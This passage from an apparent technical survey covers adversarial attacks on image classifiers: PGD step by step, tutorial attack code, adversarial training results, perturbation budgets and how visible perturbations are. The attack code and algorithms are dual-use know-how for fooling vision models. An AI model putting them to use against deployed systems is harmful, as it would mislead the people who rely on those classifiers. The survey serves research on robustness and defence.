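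The published derivation also has a gap. Paniagua and colleagues multiply both sides of the inequalities by Uᵀ, but multiplying by negative numbers can reverse an inequality, so the smaller problem is not always equivalent to the original. Leaving U on the left-hand side would avoid this without adding unknowns.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images against QuadAttacK, their own earlier attack, which solves the ranking problem in the network's last hidden layer. Each cell gives RisingAttacK first and QuadAttacK second, at 60 steps. (The paper's headings for ℓ1 and ℓ2 appear to be swapped, since an ℓ1 norm cannot be smaller than the ℓ2 norm of the same δ.)

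| Network and K | Success | ℓ2 length | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, K = 1 | 99.9% / 100% | 0.61 / 1.44 | 0.6 / 5.3 |
| ResNet-50, K = 20 | 83.1% / 83.4% | 3.75 / 10.09 | 6.7 / 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, K = 30 | 66.4% / 20.8% | 7.03 / 11.81 | 17.0 / 3.4 |
| ViT-B, K = 1 | 93.9% / 100% | 0.44 / 1.57 | 1.3 / 2.6 |
| ViT-B, K = 5 | 57.1% / 99.8% | 1.17 / 3.64 | 4.4 / 4.4 |

RisingAttacK made much smaller changes than QuadAttacK in all five cases, and its advantage in success rate was greatest for long lists on ResNet-50. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, it failed more often for short lists. Paniagua and colleagues still report that it consistently outperforms QuadAttacK, because their combined score multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of the sizes of the changes. Small changes can make up for many failures in this score, and the sizes are measured only for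 successful attacks.

These tests did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 2019 figures for ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison at K = 1, although the images and targets may differ. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.89 with nine rounds of 30 steps and 0.48 with nine rounds of 1,000, while RisingAttacK reached 0.61 in 60 steps. Each RisingAttacK step takes more computation because it needs gradients for seven logits instead of one loss.

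## Projected gradient descent and the fixed budget, 2017

FGSM and the basic iterative method are both attempts to raise the loss as far as possible within a fixed budget ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treated both as versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for optimising a function under a constraint. They used PGD both to test networks and to train them to resist attack.

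### The algorithm

For an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows:

1. Give each entry of δ a random value between −ε and ε.
2. Run the fixed network on x + δ and backpropagate to get the input gradient g.
3. Take a step of size α: δ ← δ + α sign(g).
4. Project δ onto the budget.
5. Clip x + δ to the range of valid pixel values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Start again from new random values as often as computing time allows, and keep the best δ found.

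A targeted attack uses the loss on the target class and subtracts the step. FGSM is projected gradient descent with a single step from a zero perturbation and α = ε. The basic iterative method leaves out the random start and the restarts.

Step 3 is a small FGSM step, which course notes from the University of Pennsylvania call steepest descent. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is α g/‖g‖₂.

### Projection and valid pixels

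As in the basic iterative method, the ℓ∞ projection clips each entry:

δ_i ← max(−ε, min(δ_i, ε)).

Each perturbed pixel x_i + δ_i must also stay between 0 and 1, so δ_i must lie between max(−ε, −x_i) and min(ε, 1 − x_i). Clipping to the budget and then to the pixel range moves each entry to the nearest point in this interval, so the result is the allowed δ nearest to the unclipped one.

The ℓ2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long:

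δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

Clipping the pixels after rescaling always gives an allowed δ, though not always the nearest one, because the original pixels are valid and clipping can only bring an entry of δ closer to zero. For example, with two pixels x = (1, 0.5), a budget of 0.25 and δ = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, rescaling gives (0.15, 0.2). The first pixel is already at its maximum, so clipping leaves (0, 0.2) and a fifth of the budget is unused. The nearest allowed point is (0, 0.25). To find the nearest point in general, one multiplies δ by a factor s before clipping and searches for the largest s up to 1 that keeps the clipped result within the budget. In this example s is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for plain rescaling.

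Lecture slides from Tulane University suggest projecting onto the other norm balls by rescaling too. Rescaling gives the nearest allowed point for ℓ2 but not for ℓ1. The ℓ1 projection instead moves every entry toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, rescaling (0.3, 0.1) gives (0.15, 0.05), but the nearest allowed point is (0.2, 0).

### A network on which one step fails

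The linear four-input network gave repeated steps no advantage, since its gradient never changes. Adding one ReLU unit is enough to change that. Suppose the target's margin depends on two perturbation entries:

m = −0.5 + 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 10 · max(0, δ₁ − 0.05).

Raising δ₁ helps until it reaches 0.05, after which the ReLU unit switches on and the slope changes from 4 to −6. At exactly 0.05 the maximum has no single derivative, so this example takes it as 0. The budget is ε = 0.2.

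At δ = 0 the gradient of the margin is (4, 2), so FGSM moves to (0.2, 0.2). The linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.7 there, but the actual margin is −0.8, which is worse for the attacker than no perturbation at all. PGD from the same zero start, with signed steps of 0.05, does better:

| Step | δ after projection | Margin | Slope for δ₁ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 4 |
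| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | −0.2 | 4 |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.10) | −0.4 | −6 |
| 3 | (0.05, 0.15) | 0.0 | 4 |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.20) | −0.2 | −6 |
| 5 | (0.05, 0.20) | 0.1 | 4 |

The fifth step would have taken δ₂ to 0.25, and projection brought it back to 0.20. The margin is now positive, at 0.1, which is the highest value it can reach within the budget.

δ₁ jumps back and forth across the kink because a signed step has the same length however close the best point is. A sixth step would return to (0.10, 0.20), where the attack fails again, so a program that returns only the last δ could report a failure after finding a success. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but take longer. With steps of 0.02, PGD first succeeds at step 10, after which the margin alternates between 0.06 and 0.04 and stays positive.

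### The tutorial code and raw gradients

The code that Mądry and Kolter used for the photograph of the pig is a short version of this loop. With a few names changed, it reads:

```python
epsilon = 2. / 255
delta = torch.zeros_like(image, requires_grad=True)
opt = optim.SGD([delta], lr=1e-1)         # delta is all it can change

for t in range(30):
    pred = model(norm(image + delta))
    loss = -nn.CrossEntropyLoss()(pred, true_label)
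    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
    delta.data.clamp_(-epsilon, epsilon)  # projection
```

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual optimiser for network weights. The last line clamps every entry of δ to between −2/255 and 2/255. The loop starts δ at zero, does not clip the pixels, and steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

For a targeted attack, Mądry and Kolter changed only the loss and ran 100 steps, after which ResNet-50 confidently labelled the pig an airliner. They maximised the loss on the true class y minus the loss on the target t. Both losses contain the same logarithm of summed exponentials, which cancels:

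L(x + δ, y) − L(x + δ, t) = z_t − z_y.

The code therefore maximises a difference between logits, much like the Carlini–Wagner loss, and avoids the slow start of the untargeted run. But it compares the target only with the true class, so a third class could in principle have the highest logit.

Attacks that step along the raw gradient depend heavily on the learning rate. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial on images with 3,072 values, found input gradients with ℓ2 lengths from 0.000002 to 0.003. Even at a learning rate of 1, a step along the largest gradient moves the image by only 0.003, while two random points in the same space are typically more than 18 apart. On an MNIST network, Mądry and Kolter tried a learning rate of 10,000 for 1,000 steps. The attack did little better than FGSM and left one image of a 0 apparently unchanged.

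When steps use the raw gradient, even a huge learning rate does not work for all pixels and images. With a learning rate of 10,000, clamping puts an entry at ε or −ε wherever 10,000 times the gradient exceeds ε in magnitude, as a full-size FGSM step would, but entries with gradients close enough to zero still hardly move. Signed steps make α a distance in pixel values, so one setting works for many images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave this as their reason for using them.

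Taking the sign of the gradient also changes the direction of the step. In the two-input example, moving along the raw gradient of the margin takes 11 steps to succeed instead of five, with the learning rate set so that δ₁ first changes by 0.05. The slope for δ₂ is half that for δ₁, so δ₂ moves only half as far per step.

### Why the search needs several starts

Gradient steps can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best within the budget, and in a flat region they do not move at all. Consider a margin that depends on a single entry:

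m = −0.5 + 10 · max(0, δ₁ − 0.1), with ε = 0.2.

At δ₁ = 0 the slope is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves, although δ₁ = 0.2 would give a margin of 0.5. A random start between −0.2 and 0.2 lands above 0.1 a quarter of the time, and from there following the gradient succeeds. With ten independent starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 94%.

To explore the loss of real networks, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images from 100,000 random points within the budget, each time until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attack. The resistant networks had much lower final losses.

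The searches ended at points about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss fell in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation at that image could not have led to them.

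### Training a network against the attack

Adversarial training uses these perturbations as training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote its goal as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over the perturbation:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. The order matters. As *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains, the attacker moves second and can fit δ to the finished weights. Each round of training does the following:

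1. Take a batch of images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Use PGD to train a separate δ for each image.
3. Hold every δ fixed and take one ordinary training step on the weights, using the altered images.
4. Discard the perturbations and move to the next batch.

Step 3 treats δ as fixed, even though the best δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If δ* is the only maximiser, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient with δ* held fixed. A small change in the weights shifts δ*, but at a maximum the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

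The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights and that the attack finds the true maximum. However, the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training. According to the tutorial chapter, a better attack in step 2 gives a more robust network in practice.

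For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem of finding the worst δ has an exact solution. That δ lowers the correct class's lead over the other by ε‖w‖₁, so robust training is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every lead. In a 2020 reproduction of Mądry and Kolter's example, Jiaru Zhang trained linear classifiers to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. Under attack with ε = 0.2, the ordinary classifier misclassified 18.7% of the digits and the robust one 0.45%. On unaltered test digits, the robust classifier made nine mistakes and the ordinary one made two. Zhang could not reproduce the larger effect that the original tutorial reported for the ordinary classifier.

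### Robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set ε to 8 grey levels out of 255 and trained with seven steps of 2 grey levels. They compared three ways of training the same wide network:

| Training images | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
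| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images showed the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described, and it misclassified every test image perturbed with PGD. Training with PGD gave limited protection and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by eight percentage points.

Larger networks did better. A narrower version of the CIFAR-10 network, also trained with PGD, reached 79.4% on unaltered images and 43.7% under 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks always predicted the same class when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues explained this by the shape of the decision boundary, which must separate whole boxes of side 2ε around the images instead of single points.

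The MNIST results were much higher, even though ε was 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly and 6.4% of FGSM digits. The PGD-trained network gave these results:

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
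| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Extra steps may help partly because 40 steps of size 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the full range from −0.3 to 0.3 is 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts at the wrong end therefore cannot reach the other end.

The network's first layer shows how it tolerates such large changes. Only three of its 32 filters are in use, and each has a single nonzero weight. Each filter and the ReLU after it act as a threshold that outputs zero for any dark enough pixel, so changing a black pixel slightly has no effect. This works for MNIST because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but it would not carry over to ordinary photographs. When Mądry, Makelov and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled the networks on every test image.

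A pixel below a filter's threshold has no gradient through that filter, as in the one-entry example above. This may be why restarts mattered on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 the researchers found no other settings that lowered accuracy significantly.

### Whether PGD is the strongest first-order attack

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all first-order attacks. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

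The clustered losses support the conjecture, but less strongly than 100,000 restarts might suggest. Every run used the same loss and the same kind of step, so they could all have missed the same maxima. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist and argued that first-order methods would rarely find them. Runs with similar losses can also differ in success, because an attack needs only one δ that crosses the boundary. On MNIST, the strongest search caused errors on 10.7% of the digits and a single 40-step run on 6.8%, so the single run missed more than a third of the errors that the strongest search found.

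They also tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, which left accuracies of 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, about a point higher than comparable PGD runs with cross-entropy. They optimised that loss with PGD too, so the comparison tests the choice of loss and not Carlini and Wagner's longer search.

PGD perturbations computed on independently trained copies of the networks left accuracies of at least 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10, so they did less damage than perturbations computed on the networks themselves. This is some evidence that the networks' gradients were not misleading. If the networks had resisted direct attacks only because their gradients were misleading, the transferred perturbations might well have done more damage.

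Exact calculation is a better check, but it is feasible only for small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and then used mixed-integer linear programming to determine, for each digit, whether any δ within 0.1 could change the label. The PGD-trained network had a verified accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 97.66% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, so the attack missed an adversarial example on at most about 1% of the digits. At ε = 0.3, the exact calculation took too long to finish.

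PGD is therefore a strong attack, but the name covers a family of attacks whose results depend on the loss, step size, number of steps and starting points. All of them use only first-order information. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better search could find a δ that PGD missed.

The tutorial chapter gives a similar warning about its own example. Under PGD with ε = 0.1, its ordinary MNIST network misclassified 71% of digits and its adversarially trained network misclassified 2.8%. Because a network can easily do well against the attack it was trained on, the chapter also tested the second network against other attacks. Its error rate was between 2.6% and 2.9% under FGSM, PGD with twice as many steps, and PGD with a random start. The text describes another test as a finer search with smaller steps, but the code raises the step size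 from 0.01 to 0.05.

### Training with one randomly started step

Seven steps of PGD need seven backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so each round of training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. "Free" adversarial training, by Shafahi and others, reduces this by computing the gradients for δ and the weights in the same backward pass. It updates both together, repeats this several times on each batch, and carries δ over to the next batch.

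Wong and colleagues noticed that FGSM training fails although it closely resembles free training. They suspected that the difference was the starting point, because free training rarely starts from a δ of zero. They therefore trained with FGSM from a random start:

δ ← a random value between −ε and ε for each entry,
δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇_δ L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

This is PGD with one step. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they tested each trained network with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

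| Training attack | Step size α | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's δ | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues concluded that randomly started FGSM is as effective as PGD for training. That holds against the 45.8% that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had reported, although that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. PGD training on Wong and colleagues' own faster schedule scored 4.6 points higher than their best FGSM result but took 69 minutes instead of 12, so FGSM still offers a good balance between performance and training time.

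The two rows at 0.0% are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of passes through the data, a fairly robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD while still classifying FGSM images well. They attributed this to a lack of variety in the perturbations. From a zero start, FGSM changes each pixel only by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network may learn to resist only those values. PGD perturbations for a network that had failed this way did tend to lie further inside the budget. The two-input example has the same weakness, because FGSM lands at the corner (0.2, 0.2), where the target loses, but the target wins at (0.05, 0.2).

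*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed a different cause. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With α = ε, a pixel whose starting perturbation has the same sign as the gradient ends at the limit, and one with the opposite sign ends between zero and the limit. The average squared change is two-thirds of ε², so the typical ℓ2 length is about 18% below that of plain FGSM. With α = 2ε, every pixel ends at the limit and the advantage disappears. The failure with a step of 16/255 fits both explanations, because a step that long also removes the variety among perturbations.

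The random start does not remove the problem. At ε = 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reported a robust accuracy of 22.2% for randomly started FGSM training and 30.7% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reported that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Short training schedules, such as the 30 passes that Wong and colleagues used for their FGSM comparison, can end before the collapse.

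A simple safeguard is to run a few steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. With this check, Wong and colleagues recovered networks with robust accuracies of 38.9% from the zero start and 40.4% from the step of 16/255. Instead of stopping, *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, while randomly started FGSM without the PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

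## What a perturbation budget allows, 2017 to 2026

Every robust accuracy in the previous section was measured with a specific norm and ε. For example, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's 45.8% would have been different if the limit had been 4 grey levels instead of 8, or if it had been on the Euclidean length of δ.

### What each norm lets an attacker change

The norm of the budget affects how a perturbation looks. Attacks within an ℓ∞ budget usually change every value by most of the allowed amount, which leaves a faint texture over the whole image. An ℓ2 budget leads to larger changes where the gradient is larger. An ℓ1 budget favours strong changes to the few most influential values, and under an ℓ0 budget those few can become black or white. For colour images under ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change.

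The four-input network's margin starts at −1, so the target needs a gain of 1 to tie. Each unit of budget raises the margin by 7 in ℓ∞, 3.87 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ1. The target therefore ties at budgets of about 0.143, 0.258 and 0.333 respectively, and a slightly larger budget flips the label.

| Norm to keep small | δ | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.143, −0.143, −0.143, 0.143) | **0.143** | 0.286 | 0.571 |
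| ℓ2 | (0.133, −0.067, −0.200, 0.067) | 0.200 | **0.258** | 0.467 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, −0.333, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | **0.333** |

The smallest ℓ0 budget allows one changed value, and only changing the third input can flip the label. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0 would raise the margin to 1.4. Changes to the other inputs leave the margin negative. Raising the first from 0.6 to 1 brings it to −0.2, lowering the second to 0 brings it to −0.7, and raising the fourth to 1 brings it to −0.5. Without the limits at 0 and 1, changing any one of the four inputs could flip the label.

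Attackers can also combine limits. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) sets an ℓ1 budget for the whole image and a separate maximum for each value, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) runs ℓ1 attacks under a range of caps on the change to any one value. If no input in the example may change by more than 0.2, the third input can supply a gain of only 0.6 and the first must supply the other 0.4. The smallest ℓ1 budget that suffices then rises from 0.333 to 0.4.

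On real images, the patterns can be less distinct. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on ballots both produced square noise patterns, while ℓ1 noise stayed fairly localised at small budgets. Six US election security experts looked at physical examples and chose by majority vote the levels they considered imperceptible: 16/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2, 20 in ℓ1 and one changed pixel in ℓ0.

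### Converting budgets into grey levels

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 on a scale of 0 to 1 is eight grey levels. Under the other norms, how far each value can move depends on how many values change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The table shows how far each value could move, in grey levels, under three budgets that researchers use for such images.

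| Budget | One value changes | 100 change equally | All 3,072 change equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 128 | 12.8 | 2.3 |
| ℓ1, 4 | 255 (black to white) | 10.2 | 0.33 |

If all n values change by ε, the ℓ2 length of δ is ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, this is 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by about 128 grey levels, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8. Neither budget contains the other, so robust accuracy measured under one doesn't guarantee robust accuracy under the other.

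In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation with the same 8/255 limit can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 12.2. Spread evenly over that photograph, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would change each value by only a third of a grey level. ℓ1 budgets can be given as averages or totals, which are easy to confuse. *Don't Waste the Noise* limits the average change to 4/255, which adds up to an ℓ1 norm of about 2,360 in a photograph of that size. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses totals of 10 and 20 for ordinary ImageNet networks.

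A budget's numerical value also depends on the pixel scale. If a network's normalisation divides pixel values by 0.25, a budget of 8/255 in the original image becomes 0.125. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests networks on financial images, therefore defines its budgets on the original scale and converts them for the attack.

### Changes too small to save

Saving an image rounds each value to the nearest whole grey level. Because the original values were already whole numbers, a change of less than half a level disappears and a change of 0.6 becomes 1. Rounding is most likely to disrupt minimum-norm attacks. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations for ResNet-50, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.48, would change each value by about 0.3 grey levels if spread evenly. Actual perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives rounding, but the altered image may no longer fool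 the network.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 attack methods and concluded that rounding affects 29 of them. They also tested 20 open-source tools, and 14 had lower success rates after rounding. For eight of them the gap exceeded 50%, and in some cases success fell from 100% to 10%. Carlini and Wagner had expected rounding to do only slight damage, based on MNIST. Their perturbations there averaged about 16 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly, so rounding could hardly have mattered.

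Of the 14 affected tools, only FGSM could avoid the problem through its settings, because every change it makes is a whole number of grey levels if ε is. Bu and colleagues wrote an attack that searches among whole-number pixel values without gradients, and it succeeded on nearly every image. Users of gradient attacks can at least round the image before testing whether it fools the network.

Small changes can still fool a network after rounding. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one grey level that survives saving. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* uses ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 grey level. Saving to an 8-bit file would erase every change made under the 0.25 budget and would round a change of 0.75 up to 1, which is over the 0.75 budget. Results at the fractional budgets apply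 to a network that receives unrounded values.

### Limits, penalties and weight decay

A hard limit, such as the projection in PGD, keeps δ within the budget at every step. A penalty, as in the L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks and the weight decay of the University of Toronto loop, allows a larger δ if it reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

A penalty can sometimes reproduce a limit exactly. Suppose an attacker of the four-input network wants the lowest targeted loss with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.3. Minimising

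L + (λ/2)‖δ‖₂²

gives the same δ when λ is 5.93. But this value of λ works only for this input. For the input (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.1), whose margin is −3, the same penalty produces a δ of length 0.49. The loss pulls harder on this input because the target is further behind.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* when such a coefficient exists. If the loss and the size measure are both convex, as in the four-input example, the right coefficient generally gives the same solution as the limit. Otherwise there may be no such coefficient. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no larger than some ε below 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε, but replacing the limit with a penalty c sin x never gives it. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which exceeds the limit, and when c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and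 none of the allowance is used.

An untargeted attack on a confident network may behave the same way. In the run on the pig photograph, the loss barely rose for 15 steps and then jumped. If the loss also grows faster and faster with the size of δ, a penalty will either leave the photograph almost unchanged or let δ grow past the intended size.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a requirement that must hold should be written as a limit rather than a penalty. Their argument is about training networks, where finding the right penalty coefficient can take many runs. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to make half of a network's weights zero. Each trial in an attack takes much less computation, but every image needs its own search. They suggest adjusting the coefficient during training, raising it when the limit is broken and lowering it when there is room to spare. For the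 usual norms, projection is simpler. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for quantities that are only preferences, which suits an attacker who wants a small δ but has no particular size in mind.

Weight decay can even become a hard limit if it acts separately from the gradient. Take a signed step with learning rate η that also shrinks each entry in proportion to its size:

δ_i ← (1 − ηλ)δ_i − η sign(g_i).

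If δ_i starts between −1/λ and 1/λ, and ηλ is at most 1, the new value has a magnitude of at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η, which equals 1/λ. With λ = 31.875, no entry can exceed 8/255 in magnitude. AdamW, a version of Adam, also applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, and *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) studies its connection to an ℓ∞ limit. AdamW's steps only approximate signed ones, so the bound is not exact at every step. The calculation does not apply to the Toronto loop, where ordinary Adam rescales the decay together with the gradient.

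### Changing the right answer within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a budget often fails in its purpose of ensuring that the altered input still deserves its original label. They altered inputs enough to change what people see in them, while keeping δ within the budget, and checked whether the network's prediction changed.

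For each of 100 MNIST test digits, a program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, trying small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit toward that image. The method used no gradients and no knowledge of the network. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

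| Change | Digits that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 perturbations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time. A network trained with PGD at the same budget never did, because it had been trained to give the old label for every image within 0.3 of the original, even where the digit had become a different one. The threshold filters in such networks may be part of the reason, since a filter that removes small changes to dark pixels would also remove a faint new stroke.

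A network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4 did no better. On the 100 digits altered by program at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label remains the right answer.

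The percentages for successful changes come from only a few digit images, and 0.3 is a very large budget. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust at such large budgets. But they also trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and found that even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images narrowed this gap but did not close it.

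They also give examples from photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. Other researchers had made a cat look like a shower curtain print with an ℓ∞ change of 16/255. A better norm would not fully solve the problem. If a distance measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example. Designing such a measure is therefore as hard as the classification task.

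*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a related gap between people and networks, using large changes that don't alter the network's label. It leaves open whether robustness to small perturbations helps with such changes.

### What people notice

Even when the right label stays the same, the size of δ is a rough guide to how visible the perturbation is. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested whether volunteers could tell which image in each pair of face photographs had been altered. They did no better than chance (50%) at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

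The attack method can affect how visible a perturbation is as much as the budget does. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 images altered by four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All 40 images were altered, so these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice them in ordinary use. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw one image at a time and judged 91.5% of unaltered images to be original, but only 11.5% to 57% of altered ones, depending on the attack.

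*VIP* (2025) points out that noise is more visible in flat regions than in textured ones, so a single limit for all pixels can be too loose where the image is flat. Its attack produced better-looking images with no fixed budget than with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

Many papers supplement the norm with automatic measures of similarity. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the responses of a trained neural network to the two images, and equals 0 for identical images. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives both measures at three ℓ∞ budgets:

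| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*RAID* does not call any of these changes imperceptible, because neither measure establishes what people can see. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067. That is close to the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and well above the 0.006 from high-quality JPEG compression. Some of the perturbations were visible on close inspection.

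### Budgets based on perception or meaning

Some attacks directly limit how visible a change is, rather than its norm. *IAP* (2025) confines its change to a patch and chooses the location and content that make the patch hard to see. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an earlier patch attack.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a budget based on meaning. Their measure, projected displacement, asks how far δ moves an image toward examples of other classes:

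d(x, δ) = max over u of max(0, δ·u)/g(x, u).

Each u is a unit vector pointing from x to a training image of another class, and g is half the distance to that image. A value of 1 means that δ covers half the distance toward at least one such image. Noise perpendicular to all of these vectors scores zero, however strong it is.

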